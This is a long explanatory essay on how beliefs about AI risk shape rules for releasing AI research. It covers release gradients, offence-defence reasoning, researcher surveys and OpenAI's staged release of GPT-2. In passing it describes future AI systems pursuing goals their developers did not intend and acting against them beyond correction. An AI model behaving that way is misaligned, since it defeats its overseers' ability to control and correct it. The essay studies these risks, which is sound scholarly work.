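# How arguments about AI risk shape the rules for sharing AI research, and how those rules shape the risks people see

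## What is shared when AI research is shared, and under whose rules?

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers try to build computer systems that can do things like recognise a face, translate a sentence or write an article. Much of this research happens at universities and at technology companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta, which have long given away many of their results. In most sciences, publishing a result means describing it, but AI researchers often also release a working system that anyone can download and use. Since 2019, some researchers have argued that certain systems are too dangerous to release, and laboratories, conferences and eventually governments have tried out rules to restrict their sharing. These rules are based on particular beliefs about what could go wrong, and they also affect which dangers people look for.

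A research output is anything a project can share, and outputs differ a good deal in what they let a recipient do. The most familiar is the paper, typically about eight pages that describe a method and report how well it worked. A competent reader can try to rebuild the system from the description, but this is harder than it sounds. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) cites an attempt to replicate the results of 255 manuscripts. It succeeded for 63.5% of them overall, for 85% where the original authors helped, and for 4% where they did not reply. Pineau and colleagues point out that authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to help, but the gap suggests that a paper alone often omits details needed to rebuild the system.

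Code is the set of programs the researchers ran, including the one that trains the model. A model here is usually a neural network, and training automatically adjusts its internal numbers until it does its task well. Someone with the code can repeat or alter the experiment if they can pay for the computing, which for a large model may take weeks of machine time and cost thousands of dollars or more. The dataset is the material the model learned from, such as web text or labelled pictures. A recipient can train a different model on it, or search it for private information and for groups of people it covers badly.

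A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights and the code that defines the network's structure has the trained model without paying to train it. They can run it on their own machines, train it further for their own purposes, and disable controls such as content filters, all without the developer knowing. They need suitable hardware, though, and an ordinary home computer will not run the largest models.

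A developer can also keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send inputs and receive outputs. The developer can then log or limit users' requests, or close their accounts. Outsiders can still learn some things about the model. For example, they worked out the sizes of the models behind GPT-3, a text generator from OpenAI, by running an evaluation tool through its API.

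### From fully closed to fully open

Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) arranges the ways of releasing AI systems on a six-level scale. It places systems made public between 2018 and 2022 on this scale according to how their developers first released them.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with selected samples | Gopher (DeepMind), Imagen (Google) |
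| Gradual or staged | Weaker versions first, stronger ones later | GPT-2 (OpenAI) |
| Hosted | Use through a service the developer runs | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Use from other software, sometimes with further training | GPT-3 (OpenAI) |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | OPT-175B (Meta) |
| Fully open | Weights, code, training data and documentation | BLOOM (BigScience), GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

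As release becomes more open, outside researchers can examine more of the system and the developer has less control over what happens to it. Solaiman argues that closed development concentrates power in a few rich organisations and leaves outsiders unable to check for bias, while open release makes misuse hard to trace or stop. She found that language models with fewer than six billion weights tended to be close to fully open, whereas large companies mostly kept their more powerful models closed.

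In practice, releases don't always fit neatly on this range. Staged release describes when people get access more than how much they get, and GPT-2 itself ended up downloadable. Developers can also restrict a hosted service, an API or a download to approved applicants, so an API open to anyone could reach more people than a download reserved for selected academics. A model can also move along the range against its developer's wishes. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the service began.

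An AI component can be available to people who cannot make use of it. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release, meaning whether a component is available and to whom, from access, which also depends on whether people have the resources to use it, find it usable, and find that it serves their purpose. Someone who downloads a very large model but has no machine that can run it gains little. This is equally true of people with bad intentions, so the distinction matters for risk as well as benefit.

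### Who may do what with knowledge

Surrounding rules influence how researchers choose among these options. Stephen Hilgartner, who studies science and technology at Cornell University, introduced the term "knowledge-control regime" for such rules in *Reordering Life*, his 2017 book on the Human Genome Project. Evans (2018), in a review also titled *Reordering Life*, quotes his definition of a regime as an arrangement of people, places, objects and relationships that "allocates entitlements and burdens pertaining to knowledge". Either law or custom can create such a regime.

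Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The artefacts of intelligence* (2023), applies the idea to AI and mentions the confidentiality rules between therapist and patient as an everyday case. Both hold the same knowledge under different terms. The patient has a right to the therapist's silence, which the therapist has a duty to keep. But the patient is free to repeat the whole conversation to friends, and the therapist has no right to prevent that.

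A regime can also compel people to share. The Bermuda Principles of 1996 required genome laboratories to put new sequence data into the public domain immediately. *Reordering life*, another review of the book (Garcia Sancho Sanchez, 2018), describes how the Fort Lauderdale Agreement of 2003 then gave the sequencing centres the first right to publish on the data they had submitted. The data were open, but rules still governed who could do what with them. Hilgartner made the general point in an earlier article, *Selective flows of knowledge in technoscientific interaction*, which examines which knowledge reaches whom, when and on what terms, rather than framing the matter as a choice between secrecy and openness.

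### The default in AI around 2019

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences. Two of the most prestigious are NeurIPS (short for Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). Other researchers review each submission for scientific merit, and the conference posts accepted papers on its website. After that, nobody owns the ideas. Authors can insist that later work cite them, but the conference system gives them no say over how others apply what they published. Few turn to other means of control, such as patents. Publication also brings jobs, promotion and standing, so researchers have a strong incentive to keep producing papers.

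Authors also face a looser expectation than those set by the conferences, which is to open-source their software by posting it online for anyone to download and reuse. They usually post the code on GitHub, and they are expected to post the trained model too if retraining it would cost other people too much. Shevlane describes this as the second most important regime in the field, after the conferences.

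It is hard to say how far researchers met the expectation of openness, because the figures often rely on authors' own reports, which can overstate compliance. The 2019 NeurIPS policy asked for code only from accepted papers and did not require it. According to Pineau and colleagues, 74.4% of final papers that year came with code, compared with fewer than half the year before. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023), which covers research on language processing, found that 47.5% of accepted papers claimed at submission to link to code. Extrapolating from the over-reporting at NeurIPS 2019, it estimated that the true share was perhaps 32.8%. Companies also kept some datasets private, including Google's JFT-300M collection of labelled images. These many exceptions to the norm of openness had little to do with danger.

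Shevlane states that risks to society had no specific role in these arrangements, and the record of the NeurIPS policy supports him. The most frequent objections Pineau and colleagues heard to asking for code were that some datasets were confidential, some software was proprietary, some experiments needed too much computing for anyone to repeat, and shared code might spread its authors' mistakes. None of these objections concerns what a stranger might do with the published system, though the first concerns harm to people whose medical or financial records are in the data.

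Researchers customarily published papers and posted finished models, but survey answers suggest that they held the second custom with less conviction. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors conducted in September and October 2019. Of the respondents, 84% thought that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% thought the same of the trained model. A majority, 59%, supported review before publication for work with some chance of adverse impact. The survey reached 3,030 researchers and 524 answered at least part of it, so people who care about governance may be over-represented. Some of the support for review may also be a reaction to OpenAI's much-discussed decision, seven months before the survey, to hold back GPT-2.

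### Misuse, accident and structure

People have quite different worries about AI. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued for adding a third perspective to the already common division of risks into misuse and accidents.

Misuse risk is harm that a user intends, as when a criminal uses synthetic audio or video to make phishing attacks more convincing. Accident risk is harm that nobody using the system intends. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of a self-driving car that crashes because it misreads its surroundings. Shevlane also includes biased decisions and the possibility that highly capable future systems will pursue goals their developers did not intend. Structural risk comes from AI's effect on the relations between people, firms or states. For example, if AI made it much easier to track an adversary's missile submarines, a government that feared losing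 its ability to retaliate might escalate early in a crisis. This could lead to nuclear war even if no AI system malfunctioned and nobody misused one.

These are better understood as ways of looking at a harm, since the same harm can fit more than one. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, which would make the crash a plain accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency braking. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Better engineers might have helped, and different incentives would have helped too.

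Rules about sharing research affect the three kinds of risk differently. Withholding a model can keep it from someone who would abuse it, but does much less to prevent harm from a careless engineer inside the company that built it. It is hard to see what any one laboratory could withhold that would calm a nuclear rivalry.

### A question that runs in both directions

Shevlane concluded that people who wanted to restrict AI research often started with the outputs they could control in practice and then treated those as the source of the danger, rather than first working out which outputs were dangerous. For example, every conference paper already had to pass peer review, so papers were convenient to scrutinize for ethical problems, whether or not they were the riskiest thing a project produced. Rules also affect what evidence people collect. A company that runs a model on its own servers can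 watch for abuse by its customers, but when a conference asks authors to predict the effects of a paper, they have little to go on except imagination.

Shevlane's thesis is the most detailed study of this two-way influence in AI. It follows three episodes between 2019 and 2021: OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, its decision to offer GPT-3 only through an interface, and the introduction of ethics review at NeurIPS and other conferences. Shevlane conducted 42 interviews with 37 people, most lasting about an hour, and also drew on thousands of Twitter posts, company documents and forum discussions. The interviewees included people who designed the new rules and researchers who were affected by them.

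The interviews are good evidence of how the rules worked and of the reasons people gave for and against them, but they cannot show how common any opinion was. Shevlane met some interviewees at conferences and found many others by sending bulk emails to authors, most of whom never answered. He thought that those who did were probably more interested than average in risk or publication. A few people declined because they did not think about such topics. Others seemed to treat him almost as a journalist and became defensive about existing practice. He studied the English-speaking part of the field, and two of his three episodes concern the same company. He also chose not to judge how serious the risks are, so the thesis can show that a rule favoured one danger over another, but not that it favoured the wrong one. Shevlane joined DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, in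 April 2022, after finishing the draft but before the final revisions, and he discloses this as a conflict of interest.

The largest gap concerns government intervention. In 2011 a US federal advisory board recommended against publishing two papers on making H5N1 bird flu more transmissible between mammals, and during the Second World War the US government took control of nuclear research. Shevlane found nothing comparable in AI up to 2021. The rules he observed came from laboratories and conferences, which had to rely on persuasion and on their temporary lead over competitors. Legally binding rules might work differently.

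## Why do people who fear misuse of AI disagree about publishing?

In February 2018, 26 researchers from universities, think tanks, OpenAI and other organisations published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report on how people might deliberately cause harm with AI. They considered systems that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, and chose to leave out accidents and structural risks. They expected AI to make familiar attacks take less work, so that more people could carry them out against more victims. For example, a criminal who wants to trick one particular person with a convincing email has to spend time on research and writing, which AI could automate. They also expected new attacks, such as imitating a specific person's voice.

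*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* argued that sharing every new method by default also gives malicious people better tools. It asked whether AI researchers should sometimes delay or withhold results, as computer security researchers do when they find a flaw in important software. It proposed looking into risk assessment before publication in sensitive areas, and into letting customers use a system through a central service without seeing its technical details. It also suggested that researchers could share some results only with organisations that met certain security and ethical standards, and could learn from other fields whose work has both peaceful and harmful uses.

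The authors offered these as ideas for further study. They stressed the benefits of openness and warned that a company might cite misuse when its real motive was to stay ahead of competitors, so they wanted anyone who withheld work to explain why publicly. They thought secrecy could slow down less capable people, because the less a researcher shares, the more skill and computing power someone else needs to rebuild the system. A well-funded attacker could still steal the code. Their closest thing to evidence was the crackdown on deepfakes, which at the time were mostly pornographic videos with another person's face swapped in. Reddit and other websites had begun to remove discussion of the technique, and the authors judged, without measurements, that this had probably slowed its spread at least a little.

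### Beliefs behind the disagreement

The 2018 report acknowledges that its co-authors still disagreed about a good deal. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) tries to explain why people who all take misuse seriously reach different conclusions about publishing. It points out that one document, the Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI, contains both a principle that AI research should remain open to all and a principle that it is prudent to restrict research that people are likely to misuse dangerously. Some people value openness so highly in itself that no evidence about misuse would change their minds. Whittlestone and Ovadya suspected that most other disagreements come from different beliefs about the risks, about whether restriction works, and about what the field will need in future.

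They argued that restriction has dangers of its own and warned, as Solaiman later did, that it could concentrate control of AI among a few wealthy actors. People who fear misuse can disagree about publishing because they have different culprits in mind. Someone who mainly fears scammers may want to keep a model private, while someone who mainly fears a powerful company or an authoritarian government may want everyone to have it. The worry about concentrated power is common among people who work on AI safety. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) reported disagreement about openness both within and outside that community, and thought that people were right to fear concentrated power. At the workshop behind the 2018 report, some participants considered concentration of power the biggest threat from AI.

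It is less clear that open release spreads power. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes a risk that AI development will consolidate power in a handful of dominant companies, but adds that open-source practices can help such companies strengthen their market position while they benefit from outside contributors' unpaid work. If this is right, people who oppose restriction because they fear concentrated power need a further argument that openness would prevent it.

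People who fear misuse disagree about whether withholding research makes any difference. Sceptics say that if enough people want a technology, some other group will develop and release it. Others say that even a delay can help if defenders use the time to prepare. Both could be right, since a delay could be short and still useful, but people tend to emphasise one or the other.

Future needs depend on how soon far more dangerous systems arrive. If they will arrive soon, it makes sense to practise reviewing and restricting research now, even if today's systems are fairly harmless. If they are decades away, the same procedures would burden researchers for little benefit. Two people could therefore agree that a particular model is safe to publish and still disagree about whether its developer should have reviewed it first.

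Whittlestone and Ovadya thought good procedures could ease some of the tension. A laboratory that decides alone and in private what to withhold can easily use the risk of misuse as an excuse, but doing so is harder if outsiders regard the process as legitimate. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, also from 2019, similarly distinguishes openness about systems from openness about decisions. It recommends that developers explain their release decisions, consider letting outside visitors into the laboratory, and be wary of releasing systems that are easy to misuse.

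### Openness and the race to build advanced AI

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom was concerned both with what people might do with AI and with loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. By openness he mostly meant releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas. He thought more openness would probably do good in the near term, because more people could use existing techniques at little cost. He was less sure about the period when several developers are close to building systems far more capable than humans.

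If all developers have the same code and algorithms, only computing power and data can give one a lead over the others, so the race becomes closer. Bostrom imagines that an advanced system needs six more months of safety work after it is otherwise ready. A developer with a long lead could finish that work and still be ahead. If its rivals were only weeks behind, pausing would give the lead to someone less careful, and the more rivals there were, the more likely it would be that at least one went ahead without the safeguards. A developer in a close race would also struggle to accept a safety measure that made its system much slower.

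But close competition also makes it unlikely that a single developer will monopolise advanced AI. Preventing such a monopoly was one of the stated reasons for founding OpenAI. It is difficult to prevent one while leaving any developer room to pause, because a developer far enough ahead to pause is also far enough ahead to dominate. Bostrom tentatively concluded that closer competition probably does more harm than good if the aim is to minimise the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

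One possible compromise is to publish openly now and stop when systems become dangerous. Bostrom thought this could capture many of the benefits of openness with fewer of the drawbacks, since most of what researchers publish today would have spread anyway by the time it mattered. But a developer who can stop sharing at any time has not really committed to sharing the benefits of advanced AI, and that commitment was a large part of openness's appeal. Bostrom was much more positive about sharing safety techniques, which he thought clearly good as long as it did not reveal too much else.

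Bostrom's argument depends on algorithms and code being an important part of a developer's lead. If the lead comes mostly from owning more computers, publishing code will do less to close the gap. He did not claim to know whether a lack of algorithms and code or a lack of computers would hold other developers back.

The table pairs each of these beliefs with the publication rule it most naturally supports. Many people hold more than one of these beliefs, which can support conflicting rules.

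| Belief | Rule it favours |
|---|---|
| Many would-be attackers lack the skill or money to rebuild a system | Publish the description but keep back the code or weights |
| Defenders can prepare if they have warning | Tell defenders first and publish later |
| Restriction gives a few companies too much power | Publish openly, or let outsiders oversee decisions to withhold |
| Another group will soon release the same thing | Publish now, or agree on a common delay |
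| Far more dangerous systems will arrive soon | Set up review now, even if current systems hardly need it |
| A close race would make developers skip safety work | Share safety methods and plans, but not algorithms and code |

### Who gains from a publication

Several of these beliefs are about facts, so evidence could in principle settle them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what someone would need to know to compare how much a publication helps people who would cause harm with how much it helps people who would prevent it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this comparison the offence-defence balance of knowledge. They consider mainly deliberate harm and leave out benefits unrelated to security, such as economic growth and scientific progress. A publication could therefore help attackers more than defenders and still be worth making.

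How much a publication helps attackers depends first on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Attackers might discover it themselves or learn it from other attackers. A government that employs its own AI researchers may learn little from a new paper. But Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers, since there may be many others with less talent and computing power. The contents of the publication also matter, since plenty of people might be able to rebuild a model from a paper but very few could have had the original idea.

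To misuse published research, attackers must also find it, understand it and supply whatever it leaves out, which could be almost nothing or years of work. Research intended for defence can help them too. For instance, an attacker can use a published system for detecting machine-written text to practise avoiding detection.

Together, these factors imply that a publication most helps moderately capable attackers, because the least capable cannot apply it and the most capable do not need it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone". Its width depends on the knowledge published. It extends to very capable attackers if only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, and to people with hardly any skill if the publication includes a ready-made program for exploiting a software flaw.

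A single AI project can produce several outputs, each most useful to a different group of people. A new scientific insight is most useful to experts who could not quite have reached it alone. Code matters more to less skilled people, because experts could write it themselves after reading the paper. The model's weights are most useful to people who cannot afford to train it. This is a reason to decide separately whether to publish each output.

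The same questions apply to defenders. A publication adds little if they would have worked out the problem themselves. Revealing a weakness is valuable when many are hidden, but if there is one obvious way to misuse a technology, defenders learn nothing new from a paper that warns of it. Shevlane and Dafoe add that the defenders against AI misuse are often large technology companies, such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and may be the most likely to make the discovery on their own.

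Even when defenders learn something, that knowledge helps only if enough people work on a solution, a good solution exists and it reaches those at risk. A website's owner can fix a flaw in its code for every visitor at once, but the locks in old buildings have to be replaced building by building. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss a case from 2003, when a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He wrote that the only simple and completely effective remedy was to replace the master-key system. He came from computer security, where such disclosures were normal, but locksmiths called him irresponsible.

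Many AI systems do things that people normally do, so attackers can use them to exploit ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and hard to give up. Advising the public to be suspicious can also do harm, because people may stop believing true information. Brundage and colleagues had similarly predicted that protecting people from manipulation would be much harder than protecting computers from hacking.

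Automated detection might help, but Shevlane and Dafoe give reasons not to rely on it. The team that built Grover, a model that writes imitation news articles, found that the articles left after a detector filtered its output were harder to detect. Retraining the detector on many of these articles improved it again, so defenders would have to keep retraining. In the telephone case, a detector might have to monitor private calls and would sometimes flag genuine speakers.

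Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research will help attackers more than defenders in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They relied on examples and general reasoning, and did not estimate the balance for any particular publication. Their conclusion is more persuasive for fraud and disinformation than for automated hacking, where defenders can patch the targeted software.

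### "Someone else will publish it"

Researchers often argue that publishing does no harm because another group will soon release the same work. Shevlane and Dafoe list this as another form of counterfactual possession, but they say researchers should disregard it when deciding whether to publish and instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They would also exclude the argument that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature.

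Suppose five laboratories can each build the same voice-cloning tool, and all five would prefer that nobody release it. If each expects another to release it, each can conclude that its own release makes no difference. All five then release the tool, and their prediction comes true only because they acted on it. If they had all asked what they wanted the whole field to do, none would have released it.

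This reasoning is weaker if someone will ignore the rule. Imagine a sixth laboratory that will certainly release the tool next month, whatever the others do. If the other five hold back, defenders gain a month, which helps only if they use it. One of the five might even do some good by releasing first, if it also published a way to detect cloned voices and the sixth laboratory had no plans to.

The argument about existing literature is harder to dismiss, because no new rule can withdraw papers that people have already read. But a series of small contributions can add up to a dangerous capability, even if each paper changes little by itself. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend judging a whole line of research and the methods likely to follow from it.

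The argument that "someone else will publish it" is thus a poor basis for a norm for everyone, but it can still matter to a single laboratory making an immediate decision. The same tension returned in later debates about open-weight models, where many people judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that already posed by existing models and other tools.

### A worked example

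An example with invented numbers shows how the factors combine. Each capable attacker makes one attempt against a randomly chosen target and succeeds if the target has no protection. Without publication, there are 50 capable attackers and 10% of targets have protection. Publication raises the number of capable attackers to 200, because people in the middle group can now apply a method they could not have discovered. How many attempts then succeed depends on the defence.

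| Situation | Capable attackers | Targets with protection | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No publication | 50 | 10% | 50 × 0.90 = 45 |
| Publication of a software flaw | 200 | 95% | 200 × 0.05 = 10 |
| Publication of a method for machine-written deception | 200 | 30% | 200 × 0.70 = 140 |

In both cases publication quadruples the number of capable attackers, to 200, and also improves protection. For the software flaw, most people install a patch, and successful attacks fall from 45 to 10. For machine-written deception, the defences are partial and spread slowly, so successful attacks rise to 140. If *A* is the number of capable attackers and *p* is the share of targets with protection, then *A*(1 − *p*) attacks succeed. With 200 attackers, publication reduces harm only if more than 77.5% of targets are protected, since 200 × 0.225 = 45.

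The answer can depend on how many attackers would have the deception method without the publication. If 150 would, then 150 × 0.90 = 135 attacks would succeed anyway, compared with 140 after publication. Two people could agree completely about how well the defences work and still disagree about publishing, because one thinks 50 attackers would have the method anyway and the other thinks 150 would.

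The software result also depends on timing. If the researcher publishes before anyone has installed a patch, only 10% of targets are protected, and 180 of 200 attacks succeed. Warning the software's maker privately avoids this by giving it time to prepare the patch before publication. Advance warning helps less with machine-written deception, because there may be no comparable fix to prepare.

Unlike the attackers in the example, real attackers look for weak targets and try more than once, so the 30% figure overstates the value of partial protection. The example also counts every successful attack equally, although one attack on a hospital could do more damage than a hundred fake product reviews.

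### Comparisons with other fields

People rarely attempt this sort of calculation for AI research. They are more likely to compare AI with a field that has already dealt with dangerous knowledge, and each comparison carries an assumption about how well defence works.

Shevlane and Dafoe found that the AI debate had borrowed mostly from computer security. OpenAI described its staged release of GPT-2 as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a computer security term, and one critic objected to the delay of several months by pointing out that the delay for software flaws is often about one month. Disclosing a software flaw frequently helps defenders. The software's maker can often produce a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers are also fairly likely to find a flaw themselves, since this is usually easier than making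 a scientific discovery. Someone who takes software as the model will therefore conclude that AI researchers should publish after a short delay.

The comparison with cybersecurity remains popular. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and safety called the Columbia Convening, describes the debate over open AI models and tools as a natural extension of the long debate over open-source cybersecurity tools that both attackers and defenders can use. It cites the history of those tools as a reason to expect benefits from openness. This is reasonable for tools that help defenders test or repair AI systems, but a model that can imitate people will not necessarily have the same effect.

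Biology suggests more caution. In the dispute over the 2011 bird flu papers, people worried that someone could use the published methods to make a dangerous virus. Shevlane and Dafoe do not analyse those papers, but their discussion of pathogens applies. Publishing is easier to justify if scientists can develop a treatment in reasonable time, and harder if they cannot, as with HIV, which still has no vaccine. Influenza falls in between, because vaccines exist but take time to produce and distribute. On this model, researchers might announce that a danger exists but share the detailed method only with people who need it for defence. Brundage and colleagues thought AI researchers should have a discussion like the wider debate about experiments that make organisms more dangerous, whatever conclusion they reached.

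The history of nuclear physics supports the case for secrecy. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues not to publish results on nuclear fission because he feared that Germany would build a bomb. Shevlane and Dafoe use a later example, the engineering of uranium enrichment in the 1960s. Publishing it would have made countries such as India and Pakistan more able to destroy each other's cities, and no adequate defence against a nuclear bomb existed. The knowledge would not have helped anyone improve the modest defences that did exist, such as bunkers. If AI research is like this, a short delay achieves nothing and researchers should keep the work secret for as long as they can.

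A centrifuge design has a narrow use, while the nuclear physics of the 1930s was basic science whose uses were still uncertain. Much AI research resembles that physics in this respect. Bostrom observed that basic AI research usually produces general techniques that people can apply to many tasks, so it is hard to withhold the harmful uses without also withholding the beneficial ones.

None of these fields is a good guide to AI as a whole. The software comparison works best for AI systems that find or exploit software flaws, because defenders can patch the flaws. It works badly for voice fraud, where there may be no patch. Comparisons with biology or nuclear weapons fit only to the extent that an AI publication would help someone cause large-scale harm without giving defenders a matching advantage, and critics of the publication would have to show this.

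### What AI researchers thought in 2019

The people who would have to follow any new publication rules were mostly willing to consider them. In their 2019 survey of conference authors, Zhang and colleagues defined pre-publication review quite strictly, as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publishing any work that had some chance of adverse impact. The lead and senior authors would have to take part, and the discussion would have to last at least an hour and be able to change the decision, for example by leading the authors to withhold part of the work. They told respondents to take into account the time this would take researchers.

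The 59% support for such review combined the 20% of respondents who strongly agreed that research institutions should practise it with the 39% who somewhat agreed. Another 19% somewhat disagreed, 14% strongly disagreed and 6% did not know. Some companies already did something similar. Whittlestone and Ovadya quote a document in which Google said it reviewed its research for possible abuse before sharing it.

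The survey also covered how openly researchers should share seven kinds of output. Each respondent rated three, chosen at random, on a scale from 0 to 5. A score of 3 meant researchers are encouraged to share the output, 4 meant they need a very strong reason not to, and 5 meant they must share it every time.

| Output | Average score |
|---|---|
| High-level description of methods | 4.81 |
| Results | 4.63 |
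| Detailed description of methods | 4.52 |
| Algorithms | 4.30 |
| Code | 3.74 |
| Training data | 3.54 |
| Trained model | 3.46 |

Support was strongest for sharing ideas and findings, and weaker for sharing what others need to run or repeat the work. This is consistent with a policy of publishing the paper and withholding the model, but it does not show that respondents wanted such a policy for safety reasons. The question did not mention dangerous research, and respondents may have had other reasons to support sharing data and models less strongly, such as privacy and commercial value. Even the trained model scored above 3, so on average respondents still wanted to encourage researchers to share it.

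Respondents who knew more about AI safety research, or wanted the field to give it higher priority, were more likely to support pre-publication review. But Zhang and colleagues found no significant link between either factor and how openly respondents thought researchers should share their work. Concern about safety seems to have been linked to wanting a serious discussion before publication, but not to wanting less publication in general. However, the survey did not directly measure fear of misuse, because it defined AI safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions.

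The researchers surveyed also rated how far they trusted various organisations to shape AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. Technology companies averaged 0.98, OpenAI 1.50 and non-governmental scientific organisations 2.12. Yet the review that most respondents supported would take place inside research institutions, including the companies, and they were not asked whether they would prefer an outside body to do it.

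## What did the staged release of GPT-2 assume, and what did it show?

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. It first acted on this with GPT-2, a model that could continue a few lines of text with several paragraphs of fairly coherent writing. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI's blog post *Better language models and their implications* introduced the model and explained why the lab was keeping most of it private.

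OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. But it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and even on topics common in its training text, such as Brexit, only about half of its samples were reasonable.

OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to produce false text cheaply and in bulk. Its examples were misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, spam and phishing. It therefore released only a much smaller version, with a technical paper and the code for generating text, and withheld the larger models, the training code and the dataset. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

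Shevlane's interviews suggest that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 only partly because of the model itself. A senior OpenAI staff member told him that early samples had worried people a good deal, and that some had urged OpenAI not to release the model before the US midterm elections of November 2018. Withholding it was also symbolic, because staff expected rapid progress and thought the field should change its publishing habits while the stakes were low. They also wanted to speak first, because Google researchers had begun to describe writing long, realistic articles as an exciting use of a related method.

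At first OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it announced that it would release the models gradually, so that people could study each version and see its effects before the next came out.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Released at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Samples from all four models, part of the training text, a simple detector |
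| August | 774 million | 50% | First report on the release, model agreement for sharing with partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Better detector, updated report |

The stages were about three months apart. Solaiman, who worked on the release, later wrote that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years.

### Partners and findings

Four outside groups studied the larger models before the public could download them. Cornell University tested whether people believed the generated text, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism looked at how extremists might use the models. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect generated text. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises the agreement that partners signed.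 Partners could use the model only for approved purposes, had to report every four weeks, and had to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

This gave OpenAI a lot of control over who tested its model and what they could publish. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral board choose the early testers, partly to avoid the impression that testers could lose access for reporting unflattering results.

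When it released the largest model in November, OpenAI listed five findings. People found the text convincing. In Cornell's survey, the average credibility score out of 10 rose from 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model to 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the largest. Middlebury's researchers had trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and shown that extremists could adapt it to produce propaganda. OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the largest model about 95% of the time, which OpenAI considered insufficient by itself. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had found biases in the model, but the field had no standard way to study them.

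A detector that is 95% accurate can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would catch 9,500 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 human ones, so about five out of six flagged posts would be written by people. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

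OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 model even though it wrote convincing text, was easy to adapt for propaganda and often escaped detection. OpenAI's case for release depended more on the facts that people had put the smaller models to good use, such as for help with writing and programming, that the new model's text was only slightly more credible than the 774-million-parameter model's, and that OpenAI had not observed misuse. The small gain in credibility was reassuring only if the previous model had done little harm, so that argument also relied on OpenAI's ability to notice misuse.

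### Could OpenAI see misuse, and learn from it?

Staged release works only if the developer can detect misuse of a weaker version and use what it learns to predict misuse of a stronger one. It also fails if another group releases an equivalent model first.

Solaiman and colleagues divided potential attackers into people with little skill, programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and well-resourced groups, such as state-sponsored ones. To look for misuse, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. On the forums, they found some talk of misusing GPT-2, which they attributed to press coverage, and this talk had declined by mid-May. The people involved seemed to understand little about machine learning, and OpenAI saw no sign that they had the resources or plans to carry out the misuse.

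Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not closely monitor the most capable groups, which they thought were the most likely to have the means and motive for misuse. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. Those experiments make it much harder to claim that nobody was misusing the technology. They matter less for the release decision, because a government could probably build its own version anyway.

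Monitoring could also miss less skilled attackers. Someone planning to write spam with GPT-2 may discuss it on a forum but does not need to, and the resulting messages are not labeled as machine-written.

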